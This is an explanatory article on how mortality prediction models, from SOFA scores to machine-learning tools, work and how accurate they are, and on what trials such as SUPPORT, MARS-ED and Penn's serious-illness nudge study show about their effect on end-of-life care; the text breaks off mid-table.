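# How predictions of death should inform end-of-life care without deciding it

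## Mortality predictions and the decisions they touch

A mortality prediction model is a formula or machine-learning program that uses a patient's data to estimate their probability of dying within a set time. Hospitals use these models in intensive care, in cancer clinics and on general wards. Doctors may look at the results when they decide whether to raise the subject of dying, whether to bring in palliative care specialists, and sometimes whether to continue life support. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, found that predicting death and survival was the most studied use of machine learning in that field, with forecasts ranging from 30 days to 15 months ahead.

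Doctors act on mortality predictions, and some of those actions shorten life. A prediction can then help cause the predicted death (a self-fulfilling prediction), and the death will look like proof that the prediction was right.

### What a model takes in and gives out

The time span of a mortality prediction depends on the setting. In intensive care, predictions usually cover the patient's stay or the next month, and they use measurements from the past day or so. Cancer doctors often predict survival over six months. In general medicine the usual span is a year, which fits the British practice of describing people with a progressive disease and less than a year to live as approaching the "end of life" (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, *Recognising dying*, 2026).

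The older kind of model is a points score, such as SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which intensive care units have used since the 1990s. It gives 0 to 4 points for the state of each of six organ systems: brain, lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. *Development and validation of the sequential organ failure assessment* presents a 2025 revision, SOFA-2, which kept the six systems and changed the cut-offs. The total measures how badly the organs are failing and has to be converted into a chance of death. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, related scores to deaths in nearly 30,000 Swedish admissions. Each extra point on the first day multiplied the odds of dying within 30 days by 1.35, so five extra points mean roughly four and a half times the odds.

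*Advancing screening tool for hospice needs and end-of-life decision-making process* presents a score for emergency departments in Taipei that is simple enough to add up on paper. A patient gets 0.05 points per year of age, 5 for cancer, 4 for a bad result on a quick sepsis check, 2 for an existing do-not-resuscitate order, and 2 for one further screening result. Within a year, 9.3% of patients with 3 points or fewer died, compared with 23.7% of those with more than 3 and up to 9 points, and 44.3% of those with more than 9. An 80-year-old with cancer and none of the other factors has exactly 9 points, which falls in the middle band. An existing do-not-resuscitate order would raise that patient's total to 11, which falls in the top band.

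To make a learned model, a computer fits the weights to the records of past patients. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) built a model that takes 559 inputs (age, counts of past diagnoses, the highest, lowest and latest laboratory results) and gives a probability of death within 180 days. The End of Life Care Index, which the medical-records company Epic supplies to hospitals, has a simpler form. According to *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status*, it multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the products into a total, LP, and computes 1/(1 + e^(−LP)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Epic presents the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

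Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, compared Epic's model with their university's own cancer model. The university's model has 4,279 inputs, including phrases from doctors' notes, so nobody could calculate its predictions by hand. One input is a billing code for advance care planning. For 406 of 1,399 patients, that code was among the five inputs that most shortened the predicted survival. This makes statistical sense, since doctors tend to discuss advance care planning with their sickest patients. But, as with the Taipei score, an earlier end-of-life decision raises the risk that the next doctor sees.

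The two kinds overlap. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learned a points score from intensive care records, choosing the 15 variables, the cut-offs and the whole-number points itself. Being over 80 adds 13 points and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 50 points corresponds to a 12.7% risk of dying in hospital, and 67 points to an even chance. So a learned score can still be open to checking, which is probably what matters to a doctor who doubts a result.

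### Measuring how good a prediction is

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, usually measured with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A patient at 80% risk would then be listed at 0.8%.

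Predictions are calibrated when they match observed rates, so about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should die. A score can look like a probability without being calibrated. Epic tells its customers that its index is not a calibrated risk, and that about 25% of general patients scoring 45 or more died within a year. A family that heard "45 out of 100" would very likely take it to mean a 45% chance of death.

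To act on a probability, someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient as high-risk. Sensitivity is then the share flagged among patients who die, specificity is the share not flagged among patients who survive, and positive predictive value is the share who die among flagged patients. A doctor whose patient has been flagged needs the positive predictive value, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose outcomes are already known.

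In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will die within six months. A model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 60 of the 100 who die and 90 of the 900 who live.

| | Died within six months | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Most of the flagged patients were alive six months later, and 40 patients died without being flagged. The model classified 870 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would have classified 900 correctly.

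Positive predictive value also depends on how common death is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients die, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 12 of them along with 98 survivors, and the positive predictive value drops to 11%. The value rises when death is more common. Epic developed the index in a population where about 1.5% died within a year and reported a value of 25% for its high-risk group. Gensheimer and colleagues found a value of 38% among patients with metastatic cancer, 23% of whom died. They had expected the increase because their patients were much sicker, and it does not show that the index works better in cancer.

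Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold must be chosen for medical reasons, not statistical ones, because any threshold implies an unstated judgement about harm. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unneeded interventions for each needed one. In general, choosing a threshold t means counting the harm of one false flag as t/(1 − t) times the benefit of one true flag. To calculate "net benefit", they multiply the number of false flags by this fraction, subtract the result from the number of true flags, and divide by the total number of patients.

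Parikh and colleagues chose a 30% threshold for prompting conversations, which implies that a false flag does three-sevenths as much harm as a true flag does good. At that weight, the flags in the example are worth 60 − 90 × 3/7, or about 21 true flags per 1,000 patients. That is better than flagging nobody, which scores zero, or flagging everybody, which scores far below zero. If a false flag instead did as much harm as a true one does good, the result would be 60 − 90 = −30, and the hospital would do better to ignore the flags. Since the model is the same in both calculations, good discrimination and calibration cannot justify using it without knowing which decision it will inform.

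### The decisions at stake

Law and custom differ between countries, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Decision | What it involves | Who makes it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness conversation | A structured talk about prognosis, goals and wishes | The clinician offers it and the patient can decline | It commits nobody to a treatment, though a patient cannot unhear a prognosis |
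| Advance care planning | Recording wishes for future care and naming someone to speak for the patient | The patient, with a clinician's help | Yes, while the patient can still decide |
| Palliative care | Care aimed at symptoms, quality of life and hard decisions | The treating doctor refers; the patient or family accepts or refuses | Yes |
| Hospice | Comfort care near death, usually in place of treatment aimed at the disease | The patient or family, once a doctor judges that death is near | Yes, but a missed chance of treatment may not return |
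| Do-not-resuscitate order | An instruction not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops | A doctor writes it, normally after discussion with the patient or family | Yes, until the heart stops |
| Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment | Stopping a ventilator, blood-pressure drugs, dialysis or other support | The medical team with the patient or, more often, the family | Rarely in practice |

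Palliative care is the option that people most often misunderstand. Patients can receive it without giving up other treatment, and Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, note that it often works best alongside life-sustaining treatment. A do-not-resuscitate order covers only resuscitation, but Sviri and colleagues warn that staff occasionally treat it as "do not care" and avoid the patient, so the order may do harm even though it can be cancelled at any time.

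Doctors also distinguish withdrawing a treatment from withholding it, which means not starting or not increasing it. Most intensive care specialists and ethicists see no moral difference between the two, but a larger share of patients die soon after withdrawal. In a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 309 European intensive care units, which Sviri and colleagues summarise, 53.1% of those from whom doctors withheld some treatment had died by 30 days, against 93.1% of those from whom doctors withdrew it. Some of that gap must reflect how ill the patients already were. Still, nearly half of the patients in the withholding group lived long enough for the team to reconsider, compared with very few after withdrawal. Where the prognosis is unclear, a team can instead run a time-limited trial, giving full treatment for an agreed period and then reassessing the patient's response.

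### A prompt, a piece of evidence or a rule

The same probability can enter these decisions in three ways, and much of the disagreement about mortality models comes from running them together.

A mortality prediction can prompt a conversation. Lester and colleagues imagine a doctor opening a patient's record and finding the question "Could they be dying?" on the screen, much as hospital software already prompts doctors to consider sepsis. The doctor still has to answer the question. Parikh and colleagues tried something similar in 2018, giving 15 clinicians weekly lists of patients whose predicted risk of death was 30% or more. The clinicians judged 100 of the 171 patients they assessed to be suitable for a conversation about goals and wishes. The average predicted risk was 67% among the suitable patients and 64% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clinicians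 rated only about half of the listed appointments, so the evidence is limited, but they do not seem to have based their judgments on the size of the predicted risk.

Wrongly flagging a patient does relatively little harm here. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes a hospital model for which many of the "false positives", patients who outlived the prediction, nonetheless had a terminal illness and could have benefited from palliative care.

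A doctor can also weigh a prediction alongside the examination, the patient's frailty and the response to treatment so far. To do this well, the doctor needs to know what went into the prediction. Epic's index does not include cancer stage, because hospital records do not reliably hold it in a form the program can use. An oncologist who knows the cancer has spread therefore has good reason to raise the estimated risk. The index already includes age, so raising the estimate because the patient is old would count age twice.

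Finally, a prediction can work as a rule, so that a score at or above a threshold triggers an action unless a person intervenes. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* covers nine Pennsylvania emergency departments where an Epic score of 30 or more automatically brought up an alert, although Epic's own high-risk group starts at 45. That rule only displayed a message, but a hospital could attach a referral to the same threshold, or in principle a limit on treatment. Such a rule replaces someone's judgement with the model's prediction and leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. That seems tolerable if the action is easy to reverse, but very hard to defend otherwise.

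### Why a probability does not choose a treatment

Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of dying within six months, and the estimate is perfectly calibrated. One would accept months on machines for any chance of getting home, and the other would refuse them. Their doctor ought to treat them differently, but can't tell from the estimate which patient is which.

One problem with these models is that they sort outcomes only into death and survival, so they count survival with severe impairment or on a breathing tube the same as full recovery. Patients distinguish between these outcomes. Sviri and colleagues cite a survey in which most seriously ill people would not choose a treatment if it left them alive with severe physical or mental impairment. In another study, a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as equal to or worse than death.

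A predicted risk of death also does not show how much treatment helps. The case for treating is strong if a patient's risk is 70% with full treatment and 95% without it, but weak if the risk is 70% either way.

The standard approach in medicine is shared decision-making, in which clinicians bring the medical evidence, including any prediction of death, and patients or those who speak for them bring the patient's values and goals. They discuss the options and choose together. Sviri and colleagues stress that clinicians should also give a clear recommendation that fits the patient's values, rather than a menu of options. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 randomised trials with 3,678 intensive care patients and found no significant link between shared decision-making and mortality in either direction.

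Patients in intensive care usually cannot take part in decisions, so a relative or other person, called a surrogate, decides for them. The surrogate's job is to choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows that, what best serves the patient's interests. Marshall, Davis and Fogelman (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU*, call for every unit to have a standard process for identifying the legal surrogate, and suggest that units teach surrogates what the role involves.

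A review that Sviri and colleagues cite found that surrogates wrongly predict the patient's treatment wishes in about a third of cases, and a better mortality model would not correct that. Patients also change their minds. Over one year, more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease did so at least once about resuscitation or a ventilator, so a preference on file, like a year-old risk score, may be out of date.

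## How accurate the models are, and what doctors did when shown them

In a large study known as SUPPORT, published in 1995, researchers tried to spare hospital patients a long and painful death on machines by giving their doctors better information. Connors, Dawson and colleagues describe the study in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. It ran in two phases at five American teaching hospitals and enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening diagnoses, 47% of whom died within six months.

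For the first two years, the researchers observed the care of 4,301 patients without trying to change it. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patient wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. For half of the conscious patients who died in hospital, relatives said the patient had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

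Over the next two years the researchers tried to change this. They randomly assigned 4,804 new patients and their doctors, by specialty group, to usual care or to an intervention. Doctors in the intervention group received a computed chance of survival for every day up to six months, along with forecasts of the outcome of resuscitation and of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to ask about the patient's wishes, explain the likely outcomes, and encourage planning and pain control.

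Care did not measurably improve. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with a doctor, against 37% in the control group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders sooner or more often. Patients in both groups spent almost the same number of days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. The ratio of intervention to control was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.87 to 1.07, so a reduction of more than about 13% is unlikely. Doctors in the intervention group may have known slightly better which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, but chance could explain the difference. Reported pain did not fall and may have risen.

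The forecasts given to doctors in SUPPORT were fairly accurate. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes a model based on diagnosis, age, days already spent in hospital, cancer, neurological function and 11 bodily measurements from the third day of the study. Its AUROC for six-month survival was 0.79 in the first phase and 0.78 in 4,028 patients from the second, so it was almost as accurate on new patients. The doctors' own estimates, also made on the third day, ranked patients as well as the model did but were slightly less well calibrated. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.82, which suggests that each reflected some information the other lacked.

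### A model that outperformed oncologists, up to a point

By 2022, a model could do better than doctors on at least one measure. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, compared the two at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California. Whenever clinicians there ordered a new drug regimen for metastatic cancer, the software required them to answer a "surprise question": would they be surprised if this patient died within the next three months? A machine learning model, trained on the records of 28,484 patients, estimated the same risk from 493 inputs, and the clinicians did not see its results. Over 20 months, this produced 3,099 pairs of predictions for 2,041 patients. The 74 "oncologists" were 57 physicians and 17 advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners.

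The clinicians gave yes-or-no answers and the model gave probabilities, so the researchers set the model's threshold to catch the same share of deaths as the clinicians did, about 30%. At that threshold, 60.0% of the patients the model flagged died within three months, compared with 34.8% of those the clinicians flagged. The model therefore found as many dying patients with about 40% fewer flags, but it and the clinicians each missed about 70% of the deaths.

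The results varied by type of cancer:

| Cancer | Share of deaths caught | Positive predictive value, clinicians | Positive predictive value, model | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 36–38% | 36.5% | 53.2% | 1.7 to 32.5 |
| Gastrointestinal | 52–53% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 4.1 to 18.5 |
| Genitourinary and gynaecological | 19–20% | 32.1% | 42.1% | −15.7 to 35.6 |
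| Lung | 10% | 46.7% | 63.6% | −10.6 to 43.4 |
| Rare | 22–23% | 38.5% | 60.9% | −1.3 to 45.3 |

The model's figure was higher in every group, but in the last three the interval includes zero, so the model may have had no real advantage in those groups. Those rows are based on small numbers. In lung cancer, the published percentages correspond to 14 correct flags out of 30 for the clinicians and 14 out of 22 for the model. Lung cancer also had the highest death rate of the five groups, about 23%, and both the clinicians and the model caught the smallest share of deaths there.

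The model's advantage also came late in the illness. When the researchers left out predictions made within about 35 days of death, the model and the clinicians had similar positive predictive values. The model's correct flags came a median of 28.5 days before death, compared with 37.5 days for the clinicians'. A month's warning could still spare a patient a pointless round of chemotherapy, but it leaves them little time to put their affairs in order.

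Clinicians seldom revised their predictions. Among patients whose treatment changed during the study, they revised their prediction for only 31, although judging by the outcomes they should have done so for 155. A model might help most here, because it recalculates the risk whenever new blood results arrive, without being influenced by an earlier opinion. As in SUPPORT, combining the clinician's and the model's predictions improved on either alone in one respect. Of the patients both flagged, 68.6% died within three months, although this group accounted for only 12.5% of all deaths.

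The comparison was slightly unfair to the clinicians. They answered while ordering a new treatment, which probably made some of them reluctant to say that death would be no surprise. Each also had to decide how likely death must be to count as unsurprising. The AUROC figures (0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the clinicians) exaggerate the gap, because a yes-or-no answer can sort patients into only two levels of risk.

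### Accuracy in 2026

Newer models reach similar accuracy from much less information. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a 2026 review, covers models that use only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. One group trained a model on more than 1.6 million tracings and reported an AUROC of 0.84 for death within 30 days and 0.81 for death within a year. Two other groups reported 0.88 and 0.89 for death within a year. One of these models still reached 0.85 among patients whose tracings had been read as normal, so it apparently detected signs that the usual reading misses.

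A model reported at the start of December 2026 estimates a patient's risk of death from only a photograph of their face. Indra Heckenbach and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen trained it on pictures of nearly 28,000 emergency patients at Herlev Hospital, where staff sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. IT之家's *丹麦最新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model estimated the risk of death within a day, a week and a month. It was 34% better at predicting early death than the early warning score, which staff calculate from breathing rate, pulse, oxygen level, blood pressure and consciousness. Pearson's *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (2026) reports that it also did better than measures based on blood chemistry and triage category.

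Among patients whom staff had rated low-risk, the model picked out a subgroup whose risk of death was more than 13 times higher. That could be a reason to watch them more closely, but the ratio is hard to act on without the underlying rates. If one low-risk patient in 1,000 died, for example, a 13-fold risk would be 1.3%, and nearly 99% of the subgroup would survive.

Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, the study's senior author, describes the model as putting a number on what an experienced doctor sees at a glance. The comparisons reported so far were with scores and triage categories, so it is still unclear whether the model beats an experienced doctor's quick judgment. There is some evidence from an earlier photograph model, FaceAge, which outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term life expectancy in patients receiving palliative treatment, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *AI Tool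 Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*. The Danish team also tried its model on Wikipedia photographs of celebrities who had died, which is a poor substitute for testing it at a second hospital. The team calls for prospective studies and wants the photograph to be used alongside vital signs, laboratory results and medical records.

This research has made little use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, whose search ran to February 2026, found four studies that used them, mainly to find records of conversations about goals, classify notes and detect symptoms. There is therefore little evidence about how well they predict death.

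### Deaths that give little warning

Even a model with a high AUROC can fail to predict a large share of deaths. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (Parikh, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,280 people with cancer who had died. The University of Pennsylvania's 559-input model had calculated each patient's risk of death at every clinic visit, and the researchers grouped the patients by how that risk changed over their last six months. The risk began fairly high and kept climbing for 63.9% of them, but for the other 36.1% it stayed low until about 30 days before death and then rose sharply.

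The second group got worse care by the usual measures. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose risk had climbed steadily had nearly twice the odds of entering hospice, and lower odds of dying in hospital or being admitted to intensive care in their last month. Their doctors probably saw the steady decline too and prepared for it. The result does not show that the predictions improved anyone's care.

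Some of the late rises may be due to a lack of data, since these patients had fewer visits near death and so fewer blood tests for the model to use. But the group also included people who were seen often, which suggests that some illnesses cause few changes in the record until the final weeks. The researchers warn that relying on the model could delay care for such patients. They suggest offering palliative care soon after a serious illness is diagnosed, without waiting for an algorithm to trigger it.

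Hospital patients who are very near death can also look likely to survive. In *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death*, Lynn, Harrell and colleagues (1997) used the SUPPORT data to examine the chance of living two more months that the model had given patients shortly before they died. The median was 51% a week before death and 17% the day before. For patients with heart failure, it was still 62% the day before. The doctors' own estimates were similar.

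A well-calibrated model could produce these figures. If 100 patients each have a 62% chance of living two months, about 38 of them will die in that time, all after an encouraging forecast. The forecast may seem wrong after a death even if it gave the odds correctly. Lynn and colleagues concluded that most dying patients will miss the chance to plan unless conversations happen while they still have a considerable chance of surviving. A hospital that wants to reach patients with heart failure would need to flag them at a low predicted risk of death and accept that many of them would live, which seems reasonable when the flag only prompts a conversation.

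### Common faults in validation

Published figures often overstate the models' accuracy, partly because most developers run only the easiest test, which uses data from the same source as the training records. This was true of 80 of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. Another 20 tested the model on data from elsewhere, and 21 tested it prospectively or put it into clinical use. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as which blood tests its doctors order when they are worried, and then predict less accurately at a hospital where those patterns differ.

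Many researchers also report discrimination but not calibration. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, a 2026 paper on an emergency department tool, cites a methodological review that found this pattern in studies of early warning scores. The omission matters because a model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. The Pennsylvania model had an AUROC of 0.89, but its calibration was poor for patients with predicted risks of 40% and above, for whom a doctor might most want to rely on the number.

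The AUROC depends heavily on which patients the researchers include. A group that mixes early, curable cancers with advanced ones is much easier to rank than a group in which everyone has metastatic disease. The Pennsylvania model's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 between disease groups. Zachariah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which oncologists reached 0.74 with a one-year surprise question in a mixed group, compared with 0.60 at City of Hope, where every patient had metastatic cancer. That gap doesn't show that City of Hope had worse oncologists, and the difference in time span may account for some of it.

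Positive predictive value rises with the death rate, so it means little when researchers don't report that rate. Zachariah and colleagues found publications that presented results close to random guessing as good performance. They propose dividing positive predictive value by the death rate, so that random guessing scores 1. By that measure, their model scored 4.2 and the clinicians 2.3.

Deaths can also be missing from the data. City of Hope could take up to six months to learn of a death that happened elsewhere, and the recorded death rate rose by almost a percentage point in one month as reports came in. Until a death is reported, a correct prediction of it counts as a false alarm. Accuracy is also harder to measure once doctors begin to act on a model, because their actions can change who dies.

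The review found that only 8 of the 121 studies fully addressed whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, for example by reporting accuracy separately by race, sex or income. Another 105 did not address it at all. A model can be accurate overall but perform poorly for a small group, so a doctor using one of these models will usually not know whether the published accuracy applies to a particular patient.

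### What doctors did with better predictions

None of these faults explains the result of MARS-ED, a randomised trial in the emergency department of the university hospital in Maastricht, the Netherlands. The trial tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning model that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 1,303 adults took part, with a median age of 69. Doctors saw the score for 644 of them but not for the other 659.

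RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84. The doctors said how concerned they were about each patient, how severe the illness seemed and whether death would surprise them. Their answers had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, and standard scores, including SOFA, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75. Because only 90 patients in the trial died, the size of the model's lead over the doctors is uncertain. RISKINDEX had done better in earlier tests on records from other hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98.

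The score changed the treatment plan for one patient out of 644. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%. Hospital admissions, lengths of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. A subgroup of the doctors gave low ratings for how much the score had added.

The doctors saw the score only after they had fully assessed the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, so that the researchers could first record each doctor's unaided judgement. The score could therefore affect care only if a doctor in a busy emergency department reconsidered a decision. Showing the score before the plan was made might have given it more influence, for better or worse, but we cannot tell from MARS-ED how much. The trial also took place in only one hospital and was too small to detect most effects on patients' outcomes.

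Oncologists responded in much the same way to invented patients. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer, with a good, an intermediate and a poor outlook. For each case, the oncologists estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning. They then saw the same case with an added sentence giving an algorithm's forecast, and answered again.

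The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within a third of a benchmark, which they took from a published lung cancer index and updated with specialists' advice. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. It varied widely with the wording of the forecast, reaching 82.3% when the forecast gave a range of months and 88.2% when it also compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. The comparison alone left accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.8%.

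This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the forecasts themselves instead of using a real algorithm. They centred the ranges on the benchmark, so a patient with a benchmark of 21 months got a forecast of 18 to 24, and an oncologist could become "accurate" just by repeating it. The experiment does show that many oncologists will adopt a forecast in months when they see one, which is worrying if the forecast is wrong.

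The 51 oncologists each reviewed three cases. After seeing the forecast, they changed only two of their 153 recommendations on advance care planning (1.3%) and one of their 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

In the case with the poor outlook, 98.0% of the oncologists had already recommended advance care planning and 94.1% palliative care, so there was almost no room for change. In the case with the good outlook, the figures were 64.7% and 43.1%, which left plenty of room, and guidelines recommend both steps for such patients too. But a forecast of 30 to 40 months gave the oncologists no reason to hurry. The intermediate case is the most informative because more than a quarter of the oncologists had not recommended palliative care, and almost none of them changed their minds after getting a more accurate idea of the patient's survival.

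### Why so little changed

Perhaps the doctors already knew the information in the predictions. This explanation fits SUPPORT fairly well, because its doctors ranked patients as accurately as the model did.

It does not fit the later experiments. In MARS-ED, the score matched the doctor's expectation in only 46.8% of cases. It was higher than expected in 26.6% and lower in 24.6%, but with one exception the doctors who saw an unexpected score carried on as planned. The oncologists in the vignette experiment also changed their survival estimates but not what they would do.

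Another explanation is that RISKINDEX gave doctors a risk without a recommended action. A high risk of death within 31 days might be a reason to admit a patient, to watch them more closely or to ask whether they want intensive treatment at all. In MARS-ED, 62.5% of patients were admitted anyway, so many of them were already getting the most obvious response to a high score.

This probably explains much of the Maastricht result, but it cannot explain everything. In the vignette experiment, oncologists answered questions about two specific actions, and their answers still hardly changed. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to their first answers, or that the new estimate rarely crossed their threshold for making a referral. Both are plausible, since the second set of questions came straight after the first. SUPPORT went further by providing a nurse to prompt conversations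 based on the forecasts, but the results were no better.

A lack of prognostic information may not have been the main obstacle. The oncologists in the experiment recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9% before they saw any forecast. Yet Parikh and colleagues cite evidence that 40% of patients with advanced cancer receive neither before they die. Some of the difference must come from the sample, since more than half of the oncologists were professional contacts of the lead researcher, and from the ease of giving the approved answer in a survey. But the gap also suggests that some of the care doctors intend to recommend never reaches patients. Doctors run short of time, expect the conversation to upset the patient, or have no palliative care team with room for another referral, and a more accurate forecast solves none of these problems.

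Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten explanations that critics had offered for the SUPPORT trial's failure, including that the intervention was too polite, that it presented the information badly and that doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore. They judged that none of the ten was sufficient to explain the failure. Several of these reviewers had helped to run the trial, so they were not neutral judges of its design. A combination of the faults could also still have mattered.

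A companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (Lynn, Arkes and colleagues, 2000), questioned SUPPORT's theory that better-informed individual decisions would lead to better care. It argued that habits of practice and social expectations largely determine what happens to a dying patient, and that changing a hospital's routines or financial incentives may achieve more than informing its doctors. The abstract offers this as a possibility to explore, and SUPPORT did not test it. A prediction could still be useful under this approach if it set off a routine step, such as a scheduled conversation or a referral, that would go ahead unless the doctor decided against it. A busy doctor would then not have to remember to start it.

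## Alerts that prompted cancer doctors to talk with patients

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system, introduced a routine of this kind in its cancer clinics in 2019. The 559-input model identified patients at risk of dying, and a series of emails and text messages urged their clinicians to hold serious illness conversations with them. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes the system and its first 16 weeks. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results at 40 weeks.

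### From a prediction to a text message

Every Thursday morning, the model calculated the risk that each patient with an appointment in the following week would die within 180 days. It used data already in the hospital's records, so clinicians did not have to enter anything. Parikh and colleagues found that the most useful inputs to the 2019 version included the latest albumin level (a blood protein that tends to fall in severe illness) and the number of recent diagnostic codes for cancer.

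Each clinician then received an email with the number of serious illness conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. The email linked to a secure page listing up to six of their patients for the coming week "who may benefit" from a conversation, starting with those at highest risk and leaving out anyone whose risk was below 10%. The published description of the page includes any earlier conversations and a tick box, but no percentage. Clinicians apparently received a name and a suggested action, whereas the doctors in SUPPORT and MARS-ED had received a number.

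On the morning of the appointment, the clinician automatically got a text reminder about the patient, unless the clinician had ticked a box to decline it or had already held a conversation with that patient in the past two months. The clinician still decided whether to have the conversation, and could ignore the reminder and carry on with the appointment. By contrast, some hospitals place an order that takes effect unless a doctor cancels it.

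The 10% threshold was much lower than the 30% that the Penn team had tried in 2018. A 10% threshold implies that a false flag does one-ninth as much harm as a correct flag does good, which is easy to defend when the flag is a reminder for a doctor to talk with a patient.

All of the clinicians had trained in a structured conversation guide at least three months before the new system began, and for about a year they had received weekly bar charts comparing their conversation counts with those of their colleagues. Even so, they recorded a serious illness conversation in only about 1% of appointments before the system started.

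### The stepped-wedge trial

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually adopts the new system, each at a randomly assigned time. The Penn researchers arranged nine clinics into eight groups. For the first four weeks, none of them used the system. Two randomly chosen groups then adopted it every four weeks, until all eight had it by week 17. The researchers followed the clinics to week 40, in April 2020. An ethics board waived the requirement for patients' consent because it judged the risk minimal.

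This design lets researchers compare each clinic with its own earlier weeks and with clinics that have not yet switched. If conversations were becoming more common everywhere, researchers would see the increase in the clinics that had not switched too. But once every clinic has switched, none remain for comparison. In the last 24 weeks of the Penn trial, researchers could therefore see whether the conversation rate was sustained, but not what it would have been without the system. Those weeks also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

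The trial covered 20,506 patients and 41,021 appointments. Clinicians recorded serious illness conversations in 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients before their clinic switched and in 13.5% afterwards. The rate rose during the rollout and then levelled off.

The raw figures probably overstate the effect, because the mix of clinics differed before and after the switch. In the first 16 weeks, for example, the myeloma clinic accounted for 21.3% of appointments before the switch and only 5.1% after it. Once the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, the system multiplied the odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient by 2.62 (95% interval 1.84 to 3.72), compared with about 4.5 using the raw percentages. From a starting rate of 3.4%, the adjusted ratio would give a rate of roughly 8%, not 13.5%. That is still a clear increase, and SUPPORT did not achieve a comparable one.

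Most patients still had no recorded conversation. Among those who died, the share with one rose from 19.5% to 31.4%.

### Treatment near the end of life

The researchers also measured the use of chemotherapy and checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer) among patients who died, in their last 14 days of life, when such treatment is unlikely to help.

| Among patients who died | Before the system | With the system | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
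|---|---|---|---|
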